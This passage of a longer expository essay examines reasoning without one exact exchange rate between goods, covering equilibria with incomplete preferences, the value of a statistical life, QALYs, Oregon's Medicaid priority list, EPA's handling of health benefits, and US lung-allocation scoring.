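A theatre company must choose whether to stage a musical or a new play. Its landlord must choose whether to open the large hall or the studio. Each must commit before learning the other's choice. The company, Row, cares about money and critical acclaim, and the pairs in the table list them in that order. The landlord, Column, only wants a show that suits the room.

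| | Left: large hall | Right: studio |
|---|---|---|
| Top: musical | Row (3, 0), Column 1 | Row (1, 1), Column 0 |
| Bottom: new play | Row (0, 3), Column 0 | Row (2, 2), Column 1 |

Suppose Row prefers one result to another only if it brings at least as much of both goods and more of one. Top-Left is then an equilibrium. If Row switched to the play, it would get (0, 3) instead of (3, 0), and Row prefers neither to the other. If Column switched to the studio, it would get 0 instead of 1. Bottom-Right is also an equilibrium, because switching would take Row from (2, 2) to (1, 1) and Column from 1 to 0. In the other two cells, Column would want to change rooms, so neither is an equilibrium.

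Now suppose a theorist gives Row's money a weight of w and its acclaim a weight of 1 − w. Row's four payoffs become single numbers:

| Weight on money | Top-Left | Top-Right | Bottom-Left | Bottom-Right | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Bottom-Right |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Top-Left, Bottom-Right |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Top-Left, Bottom-Right |

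If Row puts weight w on money and 1 − w on acclaim, Top-Left scores 3w for Row and Bottom-Left scores 3(1 − w), so Top-Left is an equilibrium only if w is at least one half. If w is one third, Top-Left is not an equilibrium, and Row does better with the play whichever room Column opens. If Column knows this, Column will open the studio, so the theorist has a single prediction.

Bade's theorem implies that the equilibria for all positive pairs of weights, taken together, are the two that Row's own preferences allowed. But a theorist who had fixed the weight at one third would not expect the musical to play in the large hall. If it did, she would conclude that the company had made a mistake, when the company had not gone against its preferences and her weight was wrong.

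The difference is larger when players can randomise. With a weight of two thirds on money, there is one further equilibrium, in which each side tosses a fair coin. Without weights, there are infinitely many, in which Row tosses a fair coin and Column opens the large hall with any probability above one quarter. At any such probability, the musical brings in more money on average than the play but less acclaim, so Row has no preference between them. There is no longer an exact exchange rate between money and acclaim to determine how often Column must choose each room.

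Bade's theorem also helps defenders of the single number. Any equilibrium the company and the landlord reach is also an equilibrium between players with complete preferences, given some choice of weights, so someone who watched them once could not prove that the company lacked a single utility. But a defender would have trouble choosing those weights beforehand. If she chooses them to fit what happened, she has explained the result without predicting it, like the participant who gave a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does.

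### From one answer to a range

A range can still be informative. *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* has the example of a firm that cares about both profits and sales, and may be unable to rank two results if one brings more profit and the other more sales. Suppose two such firms bottle water from free springs. Each decides how many thousand crates to sell, and the price in pounds is 12 minus the total. If both care only about profit, firm 1's best reply to firm 2's quantity q₂ is

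q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2

and the same formula holds for firm 2 with the quantities swapped. Both firms therefore sell 4,000 crates, at a price of £4.

Now suppose that each firm also values selling a crate for its own sake, at somewhere between nothing and £3, but has no exact figure. If the figure were s, the best reply would be (12 + s − q₂)/2. When s is £3 for both firms, they sell 5,000 crates each and the price falls to £2. Other figures in the range give prices between £2 and £4. An economist who knows the ranges can no longer predict a price of exactly £4, but she can rule out £5 and £1. That may be enough for a regulator to decide whether to cap the price at £6, but not whether to cap it at £3.

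The tram company is in a similar position if its passenger has no exact figure for embarrassment. If the embarrassment of being fined in public might be as bad for her as losing anything from nothing to £40, she ranks neither paying nor dodging above the other when the chance of a check is between 3 and 5 per cent. To be sure she prefers to pay, the company should check more than 5 per cent of journeys. This costs more than a policy based on an exact figure, but it doesn't require one.

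Bargainers lose more without a single utility, because they need to agree on one division. Suppose the cautious person splitting the £100 has a set of utility functions that runs from money itself to its square root. Nash's method gives her £50 if her utility is money itself, £33 if it is the square root, and every amount in between for the functions in the middle, so it no longer picks out one division. The two people may still agree, perhaps by splitting the money equally because that is the custom, but the theorist wanted to derive the division from their utilities.

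Since Bade's paper, theorists have kept extending the part of game theory that works without complete preferences. Philip Reny has studied discontinuous games, where a small change can have a sudden effect, as when a shop undercuts its rival by a penny and takes all the customers. Georgios Gerasimou has studied games in which players judge outcomes by several criteria and can reach a solution by repeatedly ruling out bad strategies, as Column did once it knew that Row would stage the play. A theorist who doubts completeness can therefore still use game theory, but more of her answers will be ranges.

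### Whether the assumption suits only toy problems

pjeby called the economic-games assumption a "spherical cow", after the joke about a physicist who begins to solve a farmer's problem by assuming that the cow is a sphere. As a general charge this is too strong. Governments have used game theory to design auctions of radio spectrum worth billions, and telecoms companies have hired game theorists to help them bid. Such a company can express most of what it wants from a licence as profit, so a single utility describes it fairly well. These problems are large and real, and the companies' aims happen to share a unit.

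The assumption is also harmless when the aims don't share a unit but every reasonable weighting gives the same answer. In the theatre game, Bottom-Right is an equilibrium whatever weights Row gives to money and acclaim, so a theorist can say so without assuming a particular exchange rate. If she also says that it is the only equilibrium, she is assuming that money has a weight below one half, and should either defend that weight or give both answers. Solving the game again with different weights usually takes little work, and shows whether her answer depends on them.

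pjeby is on firmest ground where players have several aims with no agreed unit and the theorist wants one exact answer. Suppose two countries share a river and are negotiating over how much water an upstream dam should hold back. More water behind the dam means more electricity for one country, and a greater risk of a deadly flood for both. A mediator could use Nash's method to recommend a single water level, but she would first need each government's exchange rate between electricity and deaths. If neither government had one and she supplied a figure herself, the recommended level would depend on her figure, though both governments might take it for a neutral result of the mathematics.

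## Pricing lives in regulation and health budgets

The two governments on the river had no exchange rate between electricity and deaths, but many public agencies use one every day. A transport department that can afford only one of a bypass and safer junctions has to compare shorter journeys with fewer deaths, and in the United States it usually values both in dollars. *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026) traces the requirement to weigh costs against benefits to 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies to do so for every economically significant rule. McCabe helped write such rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where a balanced approach meant putting a dollar value on health.

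### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a town of 100,000 people can cut each resident's risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000, and each resident would pay $100 for this. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, divided by the size of the reduction:

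$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which resident would have died. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the figure at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, so the department assumes that each resident would pay $142. The department adopted its first figure, $2.5 million, in 1993, according to Gribbin's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). It raises the figure with prices and real incomes, because people with more money will pay more for safety.

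A resident who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk of death doesn't have $10 million to avoid certain death, and there may be no sum she would accept to die. Both facts are consistent with her first answer, because the rate at which she trades money for safety can change as she gives up more of either, so the $10 million figure applies only to small risks.

The rate also depends on her wealth. Let p be her risk of death, w her wealth, u(w) her utility if she lives and 0 her utility if she dies. Her expected utility is (1 − p)u(w), and when p is small, the value of her statistical life is about u(w)/u′(w), where u′(w) is the extra utility of one more dollar. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, this is 2w, or $10 million for a person with $5 million and $1 million for a person with $500,000. An agency that uses one average for everybody avoids treating a rich person's death as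 ten times worse than a poorer person's. But if poorer residents pay for a safety rule through higher prices, they may pay for more safety than they would have bought.

### Quality-adjusted life-years

Health services have to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. Many do this by counting quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. Researchers give each state of health a weight from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health) and multiply it by the number of years a patient spends in that state.

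Suppose a drug gives a heart patient four more years of life at a weight of 0.5, while an operation on a worn knee raises another patient's weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years:

Drug: 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs
Operation: 10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2 QALYs

If the drug costs £60,000 and the operation £10,000, the drug costs £30,000 per QALY and the operation £5,000. With £60,000, a hospital can treat one heart patient and gain 2 QALYs, or six knee patients and gain 12.

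In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises the health service on which treatments to fund. For about two decades it generally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the UK government announced that this threshold would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The heart drug's cost per QALY is at the top of the old range and in the middle of the new one.

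### What the two figures leave out

An analyst who adds up expected deaths gives the same score to a factory that exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk and a factory that exposes ten neighbours to a one-in-ten risk. Each factory causes one expected death, which the analyst prices at $14.2 million. The ten neighbours would have good reason to object that the second factory is worse. The score is also the same whether the person at risk is a motorcyclist who knows the danger or a child who lives near a chimney.

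QALYs don't account for how badly off a patient was before treatment. Raising someone's quality weight from 0.2 to 0.4 for ten years counts as much as raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 for the same period. The weights can also put people in poor health at a disadvantage. Saving ten years of life for a patient in full health adds 10 QALYs, but saving ten years for a patient with a lasting disability and a weight of 0.6 adds only 6.

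Some people refuse to answer questions about money and death, perhaps because they consider this a taboo trade-off. Suppose 10,000 of the town's residents refuse and the other 90,000 each offer $100. If the analyst leaves out those who refused, the value of a statistical life is still $10 million. If she counts each refusal as $0, it falls to $9 million. If she assumes that no sum would be enough for them, there is no average. Another resident may say only that the risk reduction is worth between $50 and $200 to her, which implies a value between $5 million and $20 million. The published figure doesn't show how the analyst dealt with any of these people.

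A single number can take account of who is at risk and how badly off they are, if officials agree on the weights. A health service could give extra weight to gains for the worst off, just as Leila's utility function gave each of her children a separate term. Under guidance from 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted a child's life at double the adult value, but it returned to one value for all ages in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A single number still can't preserve the answer of a resident who has no exact exchange rate, because the calculation requires one.

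### Oregon's first list

The best-known attempt to run a health budget from one ranking began in 1989, when Oregon's legislature created a commission to rank treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state would pay for everything on the list down to the point where the money ran out. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, explain in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the legislature wanted to save money by covering fewer treatments instead of fewer people.

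The commissioners asked hundreds of specialists what each treatment achieved, and surveyed 1,001 Oregonians about how badly problems such as shortness of breath affect a person's health. They then ranked the treatments with a formula for cost and utility. In essence, it was:

Cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ [years of benefit × (weight with treatment − weight without)]

Treatments with a low cost per QALY went to the top of the list. Suppose a dental cap costs $50 and raises a patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.05 for four years, which is 0.2 QALYs. An operation for appendicitis costs $5,000 and gives a patient 20 QALYs. Both cost $250 per QALY, so they rank equally.

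The real 1990 draft ranked potentially life-saving surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy close to dental caps (Baron and Ubel, 2001, *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*). DiPrete and Coffman add that it ranked correcting teeth displaced by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The commissioners all disagreed with the list and abandoned it before it reached the legislature.

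For their second list, the commissioners sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery ranked highest, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that do little for anyone's quality of life ranked last. The commissioners next ranked the treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, then moved some items by hand.

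Federal lawyers then objected that the survey answers might reflect prejudice against people with disabilities, so using them could break federal law. The commissioners disagreed, but they removed the survey data and relied more on their own judgment. The argument about such weights continued in 2023, when the Oregon Health Authority told state senators in *SB 492 Information* that it shared concerns about the misuse of QALYs, but that a proposed ban was too broad and would damage its ability to judge which treatments work.

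### Bad data or a bad formula

The physician David Hadorn argued that better data would not have saved the first list. He thought people follow a rule of rescue, giving priority to treating someone whose life is in danger, which cost-effectiveness does not take into account. In the example above, 100 dental caps cost as much as one appendix operation and add as many QALYs, but few people would let a patient die of appendicitis to cap 100 teeth.

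The data were poor. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1992 that there was far too little information about outcomes to rank every service. People also seem to exaggerate how bad minor conditions are when they rate them on a scale. Baron and Ubel describe a survey about a pea-sized cyst on the hand that causes mild pain once a month. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health, the average rating was 92. This implies that curing about 12 such cysts does as much good as saving a life, which hardly anybody believes. Errors like this would push dental caps up a list whatever formula the commissioners used.

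The weight people give a condition also depends on how the question is asked. Someone may rate a condition at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), which implies that curing 100 people does as much good as saving 50 lives. When asked to choose directly, the same person may prefer saving 25 lives to curing the 100, which implies a weight of at least 0.75. Some experts therefore think that questions comparing numbers of people could build the rule of rescue into the weights.

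Baron and Ubel tested a further explanation by asking 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showing each person a list based on her own ratings. Even so, 47 of the 70 wanted to change the order. They had a weak tendency to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, with average correlations of about 0.1. Baron and Ubel suggest that people look mainly at benefit when they read a list, even if they considered both cost and benefit when rating the treatments.

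That would make the commissioners' reaction partly a mistake, but one of Baron and Ubel's own examples suggests otherwise. In an earlier study, subjects usually chose a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million over one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. When similar subjects were asked how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be equally attractive, they usually gave a number above 100. The cheaper programme costs less per life, at $400,000 against $550,000. But the more expensive one saves 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each, which is far below the Transportation Department's figure of $14.2 million for a statistical life. So the people who looked mainly at lives made the choice which that figure supports.

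The commissioners replaced the first list with another single ranking of every treatment, so their objection was not to having a single ranking. The second list used something close to lexical priority between categories. In 2006, they even went back to a formula. It combined a weight for each category, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care, with scores for factors such as suffering, lost years of healthy life and whether the condition affects vulnerable groups. The formula also included effectiveness and the need for medical services, and used cost only to break ties.

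Oregon is therefore good evidence against ranking treatments by cost per QALY alone, but poor evidence for leaving options unranked, because the commissioners knew that appendicitis should come above dental caps. Giving cost a smaller role also left only modest savings for covering more people. DiPrete and Coffman report that the treatments the state funded cost about 90 per cent as much as the whole list, because much of the expensive care ranked high. The expanded programme still brought coverage to about 1.5 million Oregonians over the years.

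### Lives lost to inconsistent spending

Defenders of a common measure can point out that agencies save fewer lives without one. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates for 587 interventions in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control.

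Tammy Tengs and John Graham then asked how many more people the country could save with the same money. In a report for the NCPA, a US think tank, Tengs describes 185 measures that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. If the country had spent the money on the most cost-effective measures first, it could have saved about 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham estimated the loss at about 60,000 lives a year.

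One of her examples compares screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, at $236 per year of life saved, with controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would save about 190 years of life instead of about three days.

A critic of the single number can accept this conclusion without putting a price on life. Saving more years of life for the same money is better in one respect and no worse in the other, so it ranks higher even in a partial order that never trades lives against money. For this reason, Tengs divided cost by years of life without giving a year of life a dollar value. A planner needs an exchange rate only to decide how much to spend in total. A planner willing to pay up to $600,000 per year of life, for example, would fund measures that one with a limit of $100,000 would reject.

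But the comparison assumes that a year of life counts the same whoever gets it, and that these measures do nothing except save lives. Heinzerling (2002) objects to both assumptions in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. A rule on toxins may also prevent illness or protect rivers, and the study did not count those benefits.

Heinzerling's most damaging objection is that the study counted spending on toxin control that never happened, so that money could not be moved to screening. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental rules, and EPA had put only 11 of them into force. Tengs later said that the study had treated only 20 of all 185 measures as having no implementation. Heinzerling infers that it counted spending on at least 59 environmental rules that no agency had imposed. Tengs replied that, according to experts she had consulted,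 some firms might have taken such steps anyway. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would volunteer for such expensive controls.

So the figure of 60,000 lives is unreliable and probably too high. But the sickle cell example doesn't depend on it, and neither does the general point that agencies waste chances to save lives when one spends thousands of times as much per year of life saved as another.

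### Putting lives before any amount of money

A critic might instead give lives lexical priority over money, like the official who refused £1 million if it carried any chance of a death. An official with that rule could not accept any added risk for convenience, and she would have to keep spending on safety until more spending could not save anyone. Tengs estimates that seat belts on school buses cost about $2.8 million per year of life saved, so the official would have to fit them before paying for any park or library.

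With a limited budget, she would also need figures like Tengs's more than anyone, because if nothing matters as much as saving lives, her worst mistake would be wasting money that could have saved one.

She might soften the rule by putting an upper limit on the value of money. If a plan saves L lives and M million dollars, she could maximise the expected value of

u = L + c × M/(M + 1)

where c is a small positive number. The earlier formula for lives and money was the case where c is 1. If c is 0.001, she will accept some tiny risks to save money, but no sum will persuade her to accept more than a one-in-1,000 chance of a death. That sounds reasonable for one person crossing one road. Applied to a country, it would be nearly as strict as the original rule, because any national road network causes many deaths a year. She could allow the network only if it also saved about as many lives as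 it cost, however much it added to people's incomes and pleasure.

Ignoring very small risks doesn't work either. If she ignored any risk below one in a million, a firm could impose 100 separate risks of one in two million on the same town. She would allow each one, but together they would give each resident a risk of about 1 in 20,000, and in a town of 100,000 about five people would die. To prevent this, she would have to add up the risks and compare the total with what the town gained from them, which requires some kind of exchange rate.

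### Health effects with no dollar figure

Refusing to price health may also lead officials to give it less attention than costs. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that EPA would stop putting a dollar value on lives saved by cleaner air. In its analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) states that it is "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine particulate matter, which causes heart and lung disease.

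The policy applies to those two pollutants, and EPA says it will last until the agency is confident enough in its modelling. EPA cites uncertainty as its reason, not a belief that health and money have no common measure. It argues that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision, especially when it used one national average for the harm a ton of pollution does, even though that harm depends on the weather and how many people live nearby.

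EPA still put a dollar figure on the costs to industry. The turbine rule has a net saving of $33.8 million to $87 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent, which gives later costs and savings less weight. The health chapter mentions asthma, bronchitis and premature death but gives no number of deaths and no dollar value, so the only overall result a reader will find is the saving.

The EPA denies that it has set the value of health at zero. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* quotes a spokeswoman as saying, "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". The distinction is correct, since an official can consider asthma without pricing it. But the legal scholar Richard Revesz says in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. Resources for the Future,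 a research institute, also warns that leaving out the health benefits tilts an analysis towards weaker rules.

The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) cites an earlier EPA estimate that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Someone who objects to pricing lives can ignore the dollar figure and still use the number of deaths prevented, but the turbine analysis provides neither kind of estimate.

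Uncertainty is a reason to give a range. Joseph Goffman, a former EPA official, told Hirji that the agency had done this in the past. Sometimes it is enough to know how large an effect would have to be to change the decision. For example, the turbine rule relaxes the limit on nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles, for some large and efficient turbines. In EPA's higher scenario, the turbines of this kind that firms build in one year cost $7.8 million more than ordinary ones, save $28.7 million in fuel over 30 years, and emit 94 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the extra emissions last as long as the fuel savings, the net saving is about $11,000 per extra ton. Leaving other effects aside, the looser limit is worthwhile only if a ton does less than about $11,000 of damage. An official can then decide by judging whether the damage is likely to be above or below that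 figure, without estimating it precisely.

### Reporting a range

An agency can also report deaths and dollars separately and see which decisions depend on the exchange rate between them. Suppose a railway regulator is choosing among three safety plans and thinks preventing a death is worth between $5 million and $20 million.

| Plan | Cost | Deaths prevented | Net benefit at $5 million | Net benefit at $20 million |
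|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers at crossings | $20 million | 5 | $5 million | $80 million |
| New signals | $90 million | 12 | −$30 million | $150 million |
| Stronger carriages | $100 million | 4 | −$80 million | −$20 million |

The barriers cost less than the carriages and prevent more deaths, so they are better at any exchange rate. They are also better than doing nothing throughout the range. But the regulator can't rank the barriers against the signals, which prevent seven more deaths for another $70 million. The signals are better if preventing a death is worth more than $10 million. This is Sen's method of allowing a range of weights, and it lets the public see which judgment the regulator still has to make. The regulator would choose the signals if it used the Transportation Department's figure.

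US agencies are already directed to consider costs and benefits that are difficult to quantify as well as those they can measure. McCabe quotes this instruction from President Clinton's 1993 order, which is still in force.

Somebody has to choose the ends of the range, and a lobbyist can press for whichever end suits her client. A regulator who avoids that argument by allowing anything from $1 million to $100 million can no longer tell whether even the barriers are worth building.

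A range also lets offices of the same government contradict one another. Suppose one office values a life at $5 million and rejects an $18 million plan that would save three people, because it costs $6 million per life. Another office uses $20 million and spends $18 million to save one person. Both values are within the range, but the government has saved one person with money that could have saved three.

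A government can prevent this by giving all its offices the same figure, as the Transportation Department does for its own analysts. If each office also publishes the deaths and the dollars separately, people who reject the figure can replace it with their own and see whether the decision changes.

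## Ranking patients for scarce organs and ventilators

When a pair of donor lungs becomes available, doctors have hours to decide who gets them. If two patients could use them and nobody can say whose claim is stronger, one of them still gets the lungs. If the doctors decline to rank the patients, the outcome depends on something else, such as who lives nearer the donor or whose doctor answers the phone first. A railway regulator who can't rank two safety plans has more time, and can publish the deaths and the costs and let a minister decide next month. Scarce organs are therefore the hardest case for anyone who wants to leave some options unranked.

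### Three ways to share three ventilators

Suppose six patients need a ventilator and a hospital has three. Doctors have estimated each patient's chance of surviving with and without one. Two of the patients, Elsie and Farid, are nurses.

| Patient | Dies without | Survives with | Added chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 95% | 30% | 25 points |
| Bruno | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Clara | 85% | 40% | 25 points |
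| Dev | 70% | 80% | 50 points |
| Elsie (nurse) | 40% | 95% | 35 points |
| Farid (nurse) | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The hospital could sort patients into tiers and treat everyone in the top tier first. If the top tier holds patients with more than an 80 per cent chance of dying, Asha, Bruno and Clara get the ventilators. Dev can't move ahead of Clara, however well he would do on one.

It could instead score each patient by adding the first two columns. Dev scores 150, Bruno 140 and Elsie 135, so they get the ventilators. Because both columns are chances of survival or death, this total ranks patients by how much a ventilator adds to their chance of survival.

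Or the hospital could reserve one ventilator for the patient most likely to die, one for the patient most likely to survive with treatment and one for a health worker. If it assigns them in that order, they go to Asha, Elsie and Farid.

| Design | Who is treated | Extra survivors, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Asha, Bruno, Clara | 0.90 |
| Points | Dev, Bruno, Elsie | 1.25 |
| Reserves | Asha, Elsie, Farid | 0.80 |

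Defenders of a single number have a strong case here, because a hospital that faced this choice 20 times would save about nine more people with points than with reserves. But they assume that only the number of survivors matters. Someone who thinks Asha has a special claim because she is closest to death, or that society owes something to nurses, will say the points total leaves that out. The hospital could add it by changing the weights. Counting the risk of death double, for example, would put Bruno first and Asha level with Dev, and Elsie would lose her place.

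### From tiers to a score for donor lungs

On 9 March 2023, the United States switched from tiers to points for ranking patients who need donor lungs. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explained the plan to the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for sharing organs. The old rules sorted patients into 36 groups by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and used medical need only within each group. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles away whose blood type was compatible with the donor's could not move ahead of a healthier patient 249 nautical miles away whose blood type was identical to it.

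The new composite allocation score gives each patient up to 100 points. OPTN changed the weights in May 2026, so the table shows the old and new weights.

| What earns points | Maximum in 2023 | Maximum from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.7 |
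| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.7 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

The weights alone don't show how much one consideration counts against another, because each also has its own scale. For patients aged 12 or over, let W be the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and T the number of days she can expect to live in the five years after one. Under the 2023 rules,

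points for urgency = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1)/24

points for survival afterwards = 25 × T/1826

Past donors got five points, as many as for an extra year of expected survival. The rate at which the score trades urgency against survival after a transplant depends on how ill the patient is. If a patient's expected survival without a transplant falls from 30 days to 29, her score rises by as much as it would for about 13 more days of life after one. If it falls from 335 days to 334, the rise is worth less than one day. Miller and Alcorn defend this difference by pointing out that a patient who can wait only four days loses a quarter of her chances each day, while one who can wait 100 days loses 1 per cent. The score is therefore a single number with exact exchange rates, but the rate between urgency and later survival varies from patient to patient.

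Doctors who think a score misrepresents a patient can still ask a panel of nine reviewers for an exception. An exception helps only if the panel knows how far to raise the score. In May 2025, members of OPTN's lung committee noted that patients in one diagnostic group were more likely to die or become too sick for surgery, even after reviewers had approved an exception (OPTN, 2025).

Hearts still go to patients by tier, a system that ignores differences in risk among patients in the same tier. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a study in which Grace Lyden and colleagues compared the six heart tiers with a continuous risk score, using records of 45,530 donor hearts. The patient first in line had an 11.2 per cent risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant when ranked by tier, and a 15.7 per cent risk when ranked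 by score. However, *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of organ allocation, warns that the sickest lung patients may not live as long after surgery, so an official may have to choose between fewer deaths on the waiting list and longer lives after transplant.

### Choosing the weights

The lung committee first asked what weights the old tiers implied. Analysts found that a points system imitating the tiers for adult donors would give 81 per cent of the weight to distance, 10 per cent to medical priority, 5 per cent to blood type and 4 per cent to age, which nobody seems to have wanted. The committee then invited patients, doctors and the public to compare the factors in pairs. The 196 people who responded generally put children, survival and hard-to-match patients first and ranked efficient transport low, though staff of the organisations that collect organs cared more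 about transport.

This is good evidence for Perplexed's side of the argument. The tiers had no weights, so officials could use them for years without noticing how much they were giving up for distance. Calculating the implied weights revealed a priority that few people would have defended.

The respondents gave biological barriers to matching about 40 per cent of the weight, but the committee settled on 15. It used simulations to see what different weights would do, and the last round compared the old rules with six sets of weights. Simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 under the old rules to between 231 and 280 under the new weights. The committee's choice gave 260. Counting urgency twice as heavily as survival after a transplant, with the same weight on distance, would have given 231, but the share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant would have been slightly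 higher, at 23.7 per cent instead of 23.4. Someone who cared only about deaths on the list would have chosen differently, and can see from the published figures where she disagrees with the committee.

### Fewer deaths and uneven gains

Adult patients received transplants at a record rate in 2024, the first full year under the score. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that the rate was 351.7 per 100 patient-years, more than three times the rate in 2013. A patient-year is one patient waiting for one year. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 18.2 per 100 patient-years in 2013 to 13.4 in 2023, then rose to 16.2 in 2024. Among the sickest patients, deaths fell from 214.3 per 100 patient-years in 2015 to 135.8 in 2024.

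The score can explain only part of this improvement. According to Powers Health's *Deaths Waiting for Lung Donation Have Dropped Under New Guidelines* (2025), about 11 per cent of patients died or left the list before a 2017 rule change let lungs travel further. That fell to about 8 per cent after the change and 4 per cent under the score, so nearly half of the fall came before the score was introduced in 2023. The number of donors also grew, as surgeons used more lungs from older people and from people whose hearts had stopped.

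The simulations show the score's own effect more clearly because they apply different rules to the same patients and donors. Under the chosen weights, they predicted about 40 per cent fewer deaths on the list. They also predicted a fall in the transplant rate from 1.77 to 1.60 per patient-year, because patients who could safely wait waited longer. The score decides who gets a lung and does little to increase the number of lungs, so extra donors more likely explain most of the rise in transplants. The score probably did save lives among the sickest, though the simulations are only as reliable as their assumptions about how doctors will respond.

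Even the death rates are hard to interpret. Valapour and colleagues suggest that hospitals quickly transplanted the most urgent patients in 2023, which left a healthier group on the list for a while. The death rate may have risen in 2024 partly because that effect ended.

Some groups gained much less than others. In 2024, Black patients received 249.6 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 365.8 for white patients and 362.0 for Hispanic patients. The score doesn't consider race, and these raw rates don't show how much of the difference comes from illness, blood type, height or something else. Patients between 150 and 160 centimetres tall had the highest death rate of any height group, at 19.1. Finding lungs that fit is nearly as hard for them as for shorter patients, but they get far fewer points for it.

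Blood type caused the clearest problem. People with type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. The first version of the score gave type O patients too little priority, and their transplant rate fell. OPTN corrected the points on 27 September 2023. In the first year after the correction, type O patients received 271.4 transplants per 100 patient-years and type AB patients received 907.9, although death rates were similar for most blood types.

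At an October 2025 meeting, a committee compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the score was introduced (OPTN, 2025). Transplant rates rose for every blood type, but least for type O. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly for types B and O. In further simulations, giving blood type more weight narrowed the gap in transplants without causing more deaths on the list or longer journeys.

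The committee also had to allow for lungs that were not offered in ranked order. Organisations that collect lungs sometimes skip patients on the list, often because they are running out of time, and federal officials found that this had become more common since 2023. Type O patients received 87 per cent of lungs from type O donors when the order was followed, but 78 per cent when it was not. Part of type O patients' disadvantage may therefore come from departures from the ranking, which better weights would not prevent.

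### The price of distance

In May 2026, OPTN's board raised the weight on distance in lung allocation from 10 to 15 per cent and cut every other weight in proportion. It did so in response to departures from the list, which OPTN says in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) should be easier to follow if journeys are shorter. By 2024, more than half of lungs were travelling at least 500 miles, up from less than 15 per cent. The board used an emergency procedure, so the change expires after 12 months unless renewed.

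The new weights make the change look smaller than it is, because the board also replaced the distance scale. Under the 2023 formulas, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one at a hospital 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points. Those 600 miles used to offset about three months of expected survival after a transplant, and now they offset nearly two years. For this pair of patients, distance counts about seven times as much as before, although its weight rose by only half.

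According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the lung committee had voted unanimously against the change. Directors of transplant programmes in California and Washington say in public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the change will harm patients in their states. They cite an analysis which found that, after adjustment, West Coast hospitals already had about 30 per cent fewer available donors than Midwest hospitals. It also found that the new rule more than doubles the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed hospitals.

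Neeraj Sinha, who works at a hospital in the network, first criticised the change and then defended it. He argues that cutting the medical weights in proportion preserves their ratios, and that giving less advantage to extreme illness may discourage hospitals from waiting until patients are desperate. The first point is correct but doesn't address the directors' complaint, which is about how medical need is weighed against distance. The second is a guess that later data could test.

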